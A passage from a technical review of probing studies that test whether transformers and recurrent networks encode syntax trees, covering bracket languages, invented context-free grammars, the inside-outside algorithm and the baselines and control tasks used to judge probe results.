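| Untrained | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Trained to calculate the value | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Trained to predict depth | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Trained to rewrite the expression | 0.53 | 0.96 |

On RSA-regress, as on the depth probe, the untrained encoder scores slightly higher than the one that learned to calculate. Plain RSA ranks the encoders in the expected order. Chrupała and Alishahi recommend subtracting the untrained network's score from a plain RSA score, which gives a gain of 0.34 for learning to calculate and 0.86 for learning to rewrite. They warn against doing the same with RSA-regress scores, because trained and untrained vectors may predict the trees for different reasons.

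They attribute the negative score to the untrained vectors being similar to one another while the trees are mostly dissimilar. This cannot be the full explanation, because a correlation does not change when all the values on one side shift by the same amount. The rewriting encoder has to preserve every digit and operator, which raises its score under the kernel, so its lead over the depth encoder may come partly from symbols rather than from a better record of the branching.

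A parallel experiment used English sentences, with the words in the trees replaced by a placeholder. RSA-regress gave 0.70 for the best layer of trained BERT-large, 0.53 for the best untrained layer and 0.50 for simple word counts. Training improved the score, but word counts, which ignore word order, accounted for much of the trained model's score.

### How counting brackets could produce the baseline

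A running count of opening minus closing brackets gives the nesting depth at every symbol:

```
(  (  6  +  2  )  -  (  3  +  7  )  )
1  2  2  2  2  1  1  2  2  2  2  1  0
```

The count requires no parsing, since it goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one. In this language, the highest count also gives the depth of the whole tree. The path from the root to the deepest digit always has two more edges than the highest count, so here it has four.

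The final count is always 0, so an untrained encoder would still need some trace of the earlier maximum. The expression's length could provide one. An expression with k numbers has 4k − 3 symbols, and its highest count is at least log₂ k and at most k − 1. Length therefore determines depth exactly for expressions with up to three numbers, and longer expressions tend to be deeper. A recurrent network with random weights changes its state at every symbol, so its final state may well differ between an expression of five symbols and one of thirteen.

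The last few symbols provide another clue, since recent input usually strongly affects a recurrent network's state. `(6+(2-(3+7)))` ends in three closing brackets, so its depth must be at least 3. A left-branching expression such as `(((6+2)-3)+7)` is equally deep but ends in only one. If the untrained encoder relies on this clue, it should underestimate the depth of left-branching expressions.

These explanations are original analysis and still need testing. Chrupała and Alishahi did not report how well length or bracket counts alone predict depth. If a regression on those quantities reached about 0.80, it would be enough to explain the untrained encoder's score. The full bracketing that guarantees one tree per expression would then also explain why depth is so easy to predict. Expressions that rely on precedence, such as `2+3*4`, avoid this problem, as do larger generated grammars without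 brackets.

### Depth and distance in bracket languages

Trained models can also track nesting by counting, without building a tree. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits (2025)* traces the circuit that determines whether one transformer closes a Python-style list with one square bracket or two. Part of each opening bracket's vector acts as a bracket detector. One attention head combines these signals into a measure of list depth, and a second head uses that measure to select one closing bracket or two.

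*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained small transformers to output the nesting depth at each position in strings with two types of bracket. A linear probe read the depth from the first of four layers with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Because depth was the training target, this shows how early in its layers a transformer can compute depth, not that predicting text would lead it to do so. Depth also leaves out the order of the open brackets. The depth is 2 after both `([` and `[(`, but if a closing bracket comes next, it must be `]` in the first case and `)` in the second.

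A probe can predict bracket depth accurately even when a string has no overall tree to recover. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) separates counting from parsing most clearly. It trained one-layer transformers to predict the valid next symbols in strings where each type of bracket must balance separately but different types may cross, as in `([)]`. Crossing pairs cannot fit into one nested tree, but probes still predicted the depth of each bracket type from the transformers with high accuracy.

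Tiwari and colleagues compared their probes with others trained on randomised labels. This control tests whether a probe can memorise arbitrary answers, but not whether a probe on an untrained transformer would do as well. A follow-up, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), reports that the gap between probes trained on real and randomised labels was 48.8 percentage points with one type of bracket and 85.8 with six. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that depth is easier to predict with more types because the count for each type changes less often. If so, the gap is larger because the target is easier, not because the model represents nesting better.

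Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, went beyond counts and fitted a distance probe. They trained two-layer transformers on properly nested strings with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels. The models predicted at least 98.2 per cent of closing brackets correctly when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. For their main model, the probes gave these correlations with the true values:

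| Test strings | Nesting depth | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training strings | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Longer than the training strings | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Deeper than the training strings | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Even on familiar strings, the probe's distance predictions had larger squared errors than always guessing the average distance. This is a poor result for a language with an exact tree and a model that performs almost perfectly. The formula may account for part of the failure, because the probe fitted the unsquared distance ‖B·hᵢ − B·hⱼ‖, which cannot exactly match a tree in which a node has three or more branches. Depth was easier to recover in harder versions of the language, with up to 40 bracket types or 18 levels and 20 times as many training strings, where the probe explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variation in depth.

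### Operator order in a large language model

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) examined whether Llama 3.2-3B, a general language model, represents the order of operations internally. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three numbers and two operators, some with brackets, and analysed the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

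A linear probe on each operator's vector predicted whether that operation comes first or second. After the attention step in the first layer, it was right on every test example, but this probably depends on how the test was built. Llama processes text from left to right, so an operator's vector depends only on the text up to that operator. If `*` is a separate token, its vector is the same in `2 * 3 + 4` and `2 * (3 + 4)`. The multiplication comes first in one expression and second in the other, so no probe could classify both correctly.

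A perfect score is possible only if the test leaves out such pairs, or if the tokenizer joins `*` and `(` into one token, which reveals the answer. The paper's illustration contrasts `(2+3)*4` with `(2*3)+4`, where the operator inside the brackets always comes first. A probe could solve that version by checking for an opening bracket two symbols earlier.

Intermediate results are more informative. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues converted the vectors at each layer into predictions of the next token, a technique called the *logit lens*. In `2+3*3`, for example, they looked for 9, the value of the multiplication. The intermediate result was the top prediction at some layer in 2,799 of the 4,401 expressions (63.6 per cent), always between layers 16 and 27. This suggests that the model often calculates a subtree before the whole expression, as in the recursive strategy.

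Multiplication may partly explain the difference from Hupkes and colleagues' GRU. A simple running total fails on `2+3*3`, because adding 2 and 3 first gives the wrong answer. Multiplication therefore makes an expression's value a better test of grouping than addition and subtraction alone. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations (2026)* uses a language close to Chrupała and Alishahi's, with full bracketing and arithmetic modulo 10, but replaces subtraction with multiplication.

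Logical expressions can help separate the effects of nesting depth and length. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks (2025)* examines each layer's predictions for nested Boolean expressions. In its examples, the correct answer appears in later layers as nesting depth increases, but the predictions barely change when the expression gets longer at the same depth. Length alone cannot explain this pattern, though it might explain the untrained LSTM's results.

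## Probing models trained on invented grammars

A network can track nesting in a fully bracketed expression by counting brackets. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this shortcut by inventing languages without brackets. Their strings use only the symbols 1, 2 and 3 and are usually a few hundred symbols long, so a single symbol reveals very little about the tree above it. A revised version of the paper was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

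The method has four steps:

1. Write a context-free grammar.
2. Sample strings from it and save the tree that produced each one.
3. Train a new language model on the strings without showing it the trees.
4. Keep the model fixed and train a probe to recover the trees from its hidden representations.

The model is trained only on strings from the invented grammar, so anything it learns about the grammar must come from them. Each symbol in a string is both one token for the model and one leaf of the syntax tree, so tokens don't need to be aligned with leaves.

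### Seven levels and three symbols

The main grammars have seven levels. The root is at level 1, levels 2 to 6 have three non-terminals each, and level 7 has the three terminals. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. A string can therefore have anything from 64 to 729 symbols, and the median in the hardest grammar is 247. Here are some of that grammar's rules, with the non-terminals numbered from 7 upwards:

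```
12 → 7 9 7 | 9 8 | 8 8 9
 9 → 3 3   | 1 1 | 1 2 1
 8 → 1 2   | 3 3 1
 7 → 2 2 1
```

Allen-Zhu and Li designed these grammars to be hard to parse from left to right. After reading `331`, a parser cannot tell whether all three symbols form an 8, or whether `33` is a 9 and the `1` begins something else. If the string continues `221`, the first reading is correct, because the second would make `12` an 8 and leave a constituent starting with `21`, which no rule allows. Other cases depend on symbols much further away. The ambiguity is *local*, because the complete string almost always has only one tree.

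The standard way to parse such strings is *dynamic programming*, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the answers and combines them. The parser records which non-terminals can cover each short stretch of symbols, then uses these records to work out which can cover longer stretches.

The models had the design of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Each was trained on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly sampled text. The hardest grammar can produce more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so a model cannot succeed by memorising them. The trained models could usually complete an unfinished string correctly.

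### Reading the symbols above each token

One probe predicts which non-terminal is above each token at each level. Another predicts whether each token is the last one in its constituent at each level.

The boundaries alone determine every tree distance. If a token ends its constituents at levels 6 and 5 but not at level 4, it shares a level-4 ancestor with the next token, three levels up, so the two tokens are 6 edges apart. The distance between two tokens that are not neighbours is the largest distance between any neighbouring pair in the span from one to the other. The only possible distances are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Allen-Zhu and Li predicted labels instead of fitting a structural probe, so their results do not show whether squared distances between the vectors match these values.

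To predict the non-terminals above token i, the probe adds up contributions from the whole string:

Gᵢ = Σ (over heads r and positions k) w(r, i, k) · fᵣ(hₖ)

hₖ is the hidden representation of token k in the last layer, and fᵣ is a learned linear map that gives each non-terminal a score. The weight w(r, i, k) sets how much position k counts towards the prediction for position i. Each of the 16 heads has its own map and weights. The weights depend on the positions but not on the symbols there, so Gᵢ is a linear function of all the hidden representations.

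The probe has to use vectors beyond token i because GPT models process text from left to right. At the first `3` of `331`, the tokens so far don't determine whether that `3` is inside an 8 or a 9, so only later vectors can encode which it is.

On the hardest grammar, the probe identified the correct non-terminal this often:

| Model (accuracy in %) | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
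|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, original design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT, fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained GPT | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Level 6 is just above the tokens and level 2 is just below the root. Relative attention takes account of the distance between two tokens. In the fixed version, each attention head averages over a set number of preceding tokens, regardless of what they are.

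Training raises probe scores by 25 to 50 points at every level for the two modified GPT designs. The original design scores lower near the root. Its next-symbol predictions also match the grammar's true probabilities less closely, so the lower probe scores probably reflect incomplete learning.

DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, does best of the trained models at levels 5 and 4 but worst at levels 3 and 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can often fill in a masked symbol from about 20 neighbouring ones, so training does little to make it learn the top of the tree. On an intermediate grammar, though, DeBERTa scored at least 99.7 per cent at every level, slightly higher than the GPT models at most of them, so their summary that BERT-like models do not encode this structure well is too broad.

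In the original GPT design, the lower levels also emerged first. After 2,500 of 100,000 training steps, accuracy was 99.5 per cent at level 6 but only 68.7 per cent at level 2, about the same as in the untrained network. By contrast, *Unraveling Syntax* reports that small transformers tend to learn the smaller grammars within a grammar in parallel instead of mastering the simplest first. A level and a smaller grammar are different units, so both findings could be correct.

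### How much work the probe does

A probe that draws on hundreds of vectors might do some of the parsing itself. It also has many more parameters than a structural probe. According to the paper, the position weights come from a vector of 1,024 numbers for each head and position. With 512 positions, they take about 8.4 million parameters, compared with 98,304 in AST-Probe's matrix.

The untrained network's scores give some idea of what such a large probe can achieve. Each level has three non-terminals, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time, but the untrained scores range from 44.6 to 71.3 per cent. Position probably explains much of the 68.6 per cent at level 2. The hardest grammar has four equally likely rules for the root, and three of them start with the same symbol, so a probe that always predicts that symbol near the start of a string is right 75 per cent of the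 time there. In the intermediate grammar on which DeBERTa did well, the untrained network reaches 92.8 per cent at level 2, so a trained score of 100 per cent is only 7.2 points higher.

Boundary scores need the same caution. At level 2, only two or three tokens in a string end a constituent, so a probe that always predicts "no boundary" is right about 99 per cent of the time. Counting errors across all levels is more informative. In a string of 247 symbols, the probe on GPT with relative attention makes an average of about 7 wrong boundary decisions out of 1,235, compared with about 75 at the untrained network's error rate. This is very good, but few whole trees of this length are likely to be perfect.

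Allen-Zhu and Li also directly tested the effect of pooling by restricting the probe to token i, with or without its immediate neighbours. The restricted probe still predicted the non-terminals accurately at the ends of constituents, where a GPT model has already processed the whole constituent. DeBERTa did not store the higher-level non-terminals there.

This check removes most of the concern about pooling for the GPT models, but it covers only tokens that end a constituent, and anyone reading structure from the model would first have to find those tokens. The researchers therefore tested boundary prediction with the same restriction, and it also worked well. The structure is thus available locally once the model has enough context, and the wide probe is mainly needed to recover it at earlier tokens.

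### Why the grammars are layered

The main grammars have what Allen-Zhu and Li call a "canonical representation", in which all leaves are at the same depth and no symbol appears at more than one level. Every token therefore has exactly one non-terminal above it at each level, which gives the probe a well-defined target. Allen-Zhu and Li do not claim that their results apply to all context-free grammars.

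The researchers also created 15 less regular grammars, in three families of five. These allow rules that replace one symbol with a single other symbol, so branches can differ in length. GPT models learned to generate strings from all three families with high accuracy. In two of the families, the same string could often have several trees, which left most tokens without a unique correct label, so the researchers did not probe the models trained on these two families.

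For the third family, the researchers limited single-symbol rules to one non-terminal per level. They then sampled a few strings from each candidate grammar and rejected the grammar if any string had more than one parse tree. They repeated the probing experiments on the remaining grammars and again found that the models encoded the non-terminals. The result therefore does not depend on equal branch lengths, but it still depends on each string having a nearly unique tree, because the researchers selected the grammars for that property.

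Allen-Zhu and Li found that an English grammar derived from the Penn Treebank was too easy a test. They replaced words with grammatical categories such as "plural noun" and removed rules that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left 156 rules. A model with 135,000 parameters produced valid strings about 95 per cent of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99 per cent, but models of these sizes could not learn the hardest invented grammar.

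Strings in the English grammar average only 28 symbols, and its 44 different symbols make the grouping more obvious. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective always belongs to an adjective phrase. In a grammar with three symbols per level, neighbouring symbols rarely make the grouping so clear. A larger grammar can therefore be easier to parse. The result does not show that English itself is easy, since the researchers had removed its rare constructions and its words. Producing valid strings may also be easier than recovering their trees, because a small model could learn which categories tend to follow each other.

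### When a string has several correct trees

A grammar with two rules is enough to make an exact tree the wrong target:

```
S → S S | a
```

The string `aaa` has two trees, one grouping the first two tokens and the other grouping the last two. Both use the first rule twice and the second rule three times, so they are equally probable. The experimenter knows which tree the program used to generate the string, but it can't be determined from the string itself. So for this string, no probe can be more than 50 per cent accurate on average, even if the model has learned the grammar perfectly.

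The limit quickly becomes more severe as strings get longer. The string `aaaa` has five equally probable trees, and a string of ten `a`s has 4,862. A low score against the sampled trees would then be almost no evidence about the model.

A structural probe has the same difficulty. If single-child nodes do not count, the first two tokens of `aaa` are 2 edges apart in one tree and 3 in the other. A model that gives both trees equal weight might place the two tokens at a squared distance of 2.5, which is the correct average but matches neither tree.

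The probability of each constituent is a better target, because the string determines it. In `aaa`, the first two tokens form a constituent with probability 0.5, as do the last two, and the whole string is a constituent with probability 1. A model can predict all these values correctly without any information about which tree the program sampled. The same kind of target suits sentences such as "She saw the man with the telescope", but the probabilities of their constituents are not known exactly.

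If the task is only to identify the root label, a string can have many trees and still have one correct answer, as long as all the trees share that label. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) studies random grammars in which the number of trees grows exponentially with string length. The paper shows that the number of rules controls how often a string has trees with different root labels.

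### The inside-outside algorithm

The *inside-outside algorithm* calculates the probability of every possible constituent without listing all the trees. It uses a probabilistic grammar, in which every rule has a probability. Suppose that `S → S S` has probability 0.4 and `S → a` has probability 0.6. For `aaa`, the calculation is as follows:

1. The *inside* probability of a stretch is the probability that a given non-terminal generates exactly those tokens. For a single `a`, it is 0.6.
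2. For longer stretches, split the tokens in two at every possible point. For each split, multiply the rule's probability by the inside probabilities of the parts, then add the results. For `aa`, this gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. For `aaa`, there are two splits, each contributing 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.144, and the total is 0.06912.
3. The *outside* probability covers everything except the stretch, assuming that a given non-terminal fills the gap. It is 1 for the whole string, and the algorithm works downwards from there. For the first two tokens, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because the top rule must apply and the other part must produce the last `a`.
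4. Multiply the inside and outside probabilities of the stretch and divide by the probability of the whole string. For the first two tokens, 0.144 × 0.24 / 0.06912 = 0.5.

With more non-terminals, the algorithm keeps separate values for each one and adds up all the rules that could apply.

The outside probabilities can also be used to predict a missing word. At a single position, they give the likely non-terminals based on the rest of the sentence, without using the word itself. Multiplying by each non-terminal's word probabilities gives the probability of every possible missing word. BERT is trained on this same task, and Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) therefore asked, in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, whether such models learn something like this algorithm.

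### Do masked-word models compute constituent probabilities?

Zhao and colleagues proved that if a probabilistic grammar generates the text, no method can predict masked words better than the inside-outside algorithm. Training may therefore lead a model to learn this algorithm, but the proof does not show that it will, because any other method that produces the same probabilities would have the same training loss.

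They also proved that a transformer can carry out the algorithm, but the exact construction is much larger than BERT-base. Their Penn Treebank grammar has 1,600 non-terminals, so for sentences of 25 words the transformer would need about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per vector. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per vector.

An approximate version that keeps only the most common non-terminals and compresses their probabilities needs just 15 heads per layer. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same approximations to newspaper sentences, the F1 for constituents fell from 78.8 to 71.3 per cent. Fifteen heads per layer is realistic, but for a 25-word sentence the construction still requires 51 layers and 1,275 numbers per vector. The result shows that approximate parsing can require far fewer resources than exact parsing, but it doesn't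 show that BERT-base could run this particular method.

For their experiments, they trained versions of RoBERTa on sentences generated from the English grammar. The sentences follow its rules but have no meaning, so a probe cannot use the fact that chefs are more likely than stores to run out of food. The first probe used neighbouring words, much as AST-Probe does. For each word, it predicted whether the lowest common ancestor with the next word was deeper or shallower in the tree than the one with the previous word. An algorithm then built an unlabelled tree. These are the average scores per sentence on the generated text, using the best layer:

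| Source of the trees | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Inside-outside with the true grammar | 81.6 |
| 12-layer model, small neural network as probe | 73.7 |
| 12-layer model, linear probe | 71.3 |
| 1-layer model, linear probe | 63.2 |
| Vectors before the first layer | below 41 |

The inside-outside algorithm (top row) uses the exact rules and their probabilities, yet it misses nearly a fifth of the constituents, because many sentences have several plausible trees and the reference is only one of them. Its score is therefore a more realistic ceiling for the probes than 100, and the linear probe's 71.3 is 87 per cent of it. Researchers cannot calculate this ceiling for human-annotated English, because they do not have the grammar that produced the sentences.

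The bottom row is a weaker baseline than an untrained network would be. Zhao and colleagues did check whether their probes could learn arbitrary labels assigned to individual words. The neural probe was only slightly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at learning the arbitrary labels, so its small advantage on the real task is less convincing evidence about the model.

The second probe tested the better target directly. It took the last-layer vectors of the first and last words in a stretch and predicted how likely that stretch was to be a constituent. On newspaper sentences, its predictions for the 12-layer model correlated with the inside-outside probabilities as follows:

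| Length of stretch | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Small neural network | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Results for short stretches provide little evidence about the algorithm, because whether "the store" is a constituent is usually obvious from the two words and their neighbours. A stretch of ten words is harder, and the correlation of 0.77 suggests that the vectors contain a good deal of what inside-outside would calculate. However, only the neural network probe reaches that value, and it may have done part of the calculation itself. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model holds the right probabilities, not that it computed them in the same order as the algorithm.

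Evidence from a model's own predictions avoids the problem of an overly powerful probe. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings whose trees all had the same shape, with four levels of branching and 16 leaves in the main experiments. Only the symbols on the tree varied, so a simplified form of the inside-outside algorithm could give the exact probability of each symbol.

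The transformers' predicted probabilities closely matched the exact ones. In some experiments, the researchers weakened the links between distant symbols so that no method could identify the root with certainty. The models learned to give suitably uncertain answers, even though their training data included only one correct root for each string and not the probabilities. The researchers also trained models on strings with one pattern of links and tested them on another. The models were then wrong as often as the exact algorithm was when it was set up for the training pattern. This is strong evidence that the models compute approximately the same function as the algorithm, though only for short strings with a fixed tree.

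Masked-word training can teach a model about the whole tree when the string has 16 symbols, which qualifies Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation for DeBERTa. The difficulty at 247 symbols may come as much from the longer strings and varying tree shapes as from the masked-word task.

The internal steps could still differ from the textbook version. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Zhou et al., 2026) showed that when the tree shape is fixed, a single final layer after the upward pass can replace the whole downward pass. Transformers can learn this shorter solution.

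### Different attention patterns for the same language

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of dynamic programming in their models' attention as well as in their vectors. To combine two neighbouring constituents, a parser has to retrieve what it stored at the end of the earlier one. After subtracting the average effect of distance, they found that tokens at the end of a constituent gave extra attention to the nearest earlier constituent ends. They took this as evidence that GPT models largely imitate dynamic programming.

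Their own fixed-attention model complicates this interpretation, because its attention never depends on the symbols and so cannot be directed to constituent ends. Yet it matched the other modified GPT in the table above and learned the hard grammars better than the original GPT design. A model can therefore encode the structure without attending to constituent ends, though some models may find the structure that way.

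Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in a simpler language in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of two types of bracket, nested up to four levels deep. A natural solution is to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, since it determines which closing bracket can come next. All the models predicted the final closing bracket correctly at least 97 per cent of the time on strings like those in training, but most did not attend this way.

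The researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the resulting attention patterns. For one test string, two trained models differed by an average of 2.20 or 2.27, depending on the design, while two random patterns differed by an average of 2.85. Models that solved the task equally well therefore had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random ones.

A model can solve the task even with completely uniform attention. Suppose the first layer gives every bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. If the opening and closing brackets of a matched pair make opposite contributions, they cancel in the sum, leaving only the contributions of brackets that are still open. The rest of the network can then pick out the deepest one. Models with uniform attention fitted this language with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

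This solution needs the type and depth of each bracket but not the distances between tokens. That may help explain why Sharma and colleagues' distance probe did so badly on models that predicted brackets almost perfectly.

Wen and colleagues also proved that inspecting any single weight matrix can be misleading, because two transformers that behave differently can share that matrix. Their argument applies to methods that examine one component at a time and does not invalidate probes of hidden representations. It does show that two equally accurate models may work differently inside. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each combination of model and grammar only once. Their probe results agree across several designs and grammars, which makes an accident unlikely, but the details of attention in any one model might change with a different random initialization.

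### What existence proofs leave open

In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved that a GPT-style transformer can represent layered grammars using relatively few layers. For a grammar of depth d, their construction has d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 simpler layers. Each block identifies the non-terminals one level higher in the tree. Zhao and colleagues' construction needs more layers as the sentence gets longer, and sentence length can grow exponentially with the depth of the grammar.

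The construction needs fewer layers but more width. Every block has a separate attention head for each possible tree shape, and each head combines a fixed set of positions. If every node could have either two or three children, six levels of rules would allow about 10⁸⁸ shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that, because the width depends on the number of shapes, their result does not give tight bounds for complex corpora such as the Penn Treebank.

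The theorem also requires all the rules for a given non-terminal to have the same length. Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar breaks this condition, since the non-terminal 8 can become either `1 2` or `3 3 1`. Nandakumar and colleagues present their theorem as a theoretical framework for Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but it does not directly cover this grammar. A trained GPT with 12 heads per layer must handle the different rule lengths in some way the theorem does not describe.

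An existence proof shows that suitable weights exist for a network of a certain size, but not that training will find them or that a model with good predictions has found them. Very different weights may also work equally well, and Wen and colleagues found many such solutions for brackets. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers that reuse their layers and have extra blank positions can parse very quickly in parallel, but cautions that such results do not capture what transformers can do in practice.

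In Nandakumar and colleagues' construction, each grammatical state has its own neurons, so a linear probe could easily read the non-terminals. The researchers see this as consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's results. But they chose that encoding themselves, and trained models often pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions. They say it is an open question how training produces such a compressed code for grammar.

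## Ruling out brackets, token distance and vocabulary as explanations

A structural probe can score well on code even if the model has learned no syntax, because the text gives away much of the tree. Brackets and indentation mark groups openly, neighbouring tokens often share a parent, and a keyword such as `for` nearly always has the same place in its construct. An experimenter therefore has to find out how far these cues go by themselves. The usual comparisons each exclude something different:

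| Comparison | What the probe can still use | What it excludes if the trained model's score holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings without context | token identity, sometimes position | vocabulary alone |
| Untrained network | token identity, position, random mixing of tokens | the network's design without learning |
| Rule-based tree | no vectors at all | that particular rule |
| Control task with random targets | anything that helps it memorise | a probe that could learn almost any target |
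| Smaller probe | the same vectors, fewer parameters | computation inside the probe |

### Baselines without context or training

Hernández López and colleagues ran the first two comparisons in three languages when they tested AST-Probe. In JavaScript, F1 was 0.366 for the token vectors alone, 0.364 for the untrained network and 0.720 for the best trained model. In Go, the three scores were 0.459, 0.469 and 0.822. The best trained model beat the better baseline by about 0.35 in both languages, so Go's higher score probably comes from tokens that reveal more of the tree rather than from models encoding Go's syntax better.

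A trained network that outscores an untrained one has learned something useful for predicting the tree, but that could be as simple as bracket matching. If the untrained network does as well or better, as happened with the arithmetic encoder on tree depth, the score is no evidence of learning. The trained network may still encode the tree, and the target may be too easy to show a difference.

### Trees built from simple rules

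Rule-based trees show what a specific cue can achieve without a model. Take this Python loop:

```
for x in xs:
    if x > 0:
        total = total + x * w
```

Ignoring labels, the loop has six constituents of more than one token: the whole loop, the `if` statement, `x > 0`, the assignment, `total + x * w` and `x * w`. A right-branching tree splits off the first token at every step, so it contains every stretch that runs to the last token, including five of the six constituents. It also contains eleven false constituents, so its F1 is only 0.45. A rule that groups each indented block with the line above it finds the loop, the `if` statement and the assignment, with no false constituents, for an F1 of 0.67. Adding a table of operator precedence recovers the other three.

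Such rules can be fragile. If another statement followed the loop, none of the six constituents would reach the last token, and the right-branching tree would miss them all. Wan and colleagues observed that syntax trees of code tend to lean right and added an adjustable rightward bias to the trees they induced without training. They reasoned that if the bias does not change a model's result, the model already captures it to some extent, but they had no such check for their distance probe.

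Researchers can also test whether a probe's trees match the true syntax trees better than trees built by a simple rule. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) compares each tree from the probe with the true dependency tree and with a chain that links every word to its neighbours. The probe's trees eventually matched the true trees better than the chain for models trained on speech, but matched the chain better for a model trained on non-speech sounds. The same comparison would work for code, with an indentation or bracket tree in place of the chain.

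### Control tasks and probe size

A good score may also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimated this capacity by training the same probe on random targets. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For dependency edges, they randomly told each word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe can learn these targets only by recognising each word and memorising its assignment. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. With vectors from ELMo's first layer, the results were:

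| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The bilinear probe scores each pair of word vectors with a single matrix, which makes it the closest of these to a structural probe. The neural network found 3.3 points more of the real edges, but it learned the random attachments even better, so its extra accuracy could come from memorising how particular words usually attach.

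Limiting the size of the probe reduced this problem for part-of-speech tagging. Restricting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10 left its accuracy at 97.0 per cent and raised selectivity to 33.0. Cutting the neural network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, again with almost no loss of accuracy. A score that stays high under such a limit is hard to attribute to the probe, but a sharp drop is ambiguous because the model may encode the tree in more dimensions than the limit allows.

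Selectivity can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. On part-of-speech tagging, probes on an untrained network reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, close to the 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second layer, but their selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained vectors rely much more on recognising individual words.

Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word one fixed tag, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best strategy for such a task is to memorise the tags, so it hardly resembles the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, even though its other tests had suggested that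 the method learns little by itself. It therefore questions whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Vectors that keep word identities distinct make any assignment of tags by word easier to learn.

These control tasks would probably be less informative for code. A few keywords and punctuation marks make up many of its tokens, and even a small probe can memorise the random targets assigned to them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's languages, it would have only three assignments to memorise. By contrast, many identifiers in the test set never occur in training, so the probe cannot learn their random targets at all. Selectivity would then depend heavily on the mix of names and punctuation.

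A different way of randomising avoids this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gives all states at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

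For a structural probe, an experimenter could group token pairs by type and by distance in the text, then shuffle the tree distances within each group. But the shuffled distances would usually no longer fit any tree, so the probe might fail on them for geometric reasons, which would make the real result look more impressive than it is.

### Closeness in the text

The best evidence on text distance comes from English. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. They tested the probes on 1,869 further sentences and 80,000 generated ones. The probes favoured words that are close together and were less accurate on edges deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probes did about as well as raw distances between the model's vectors.

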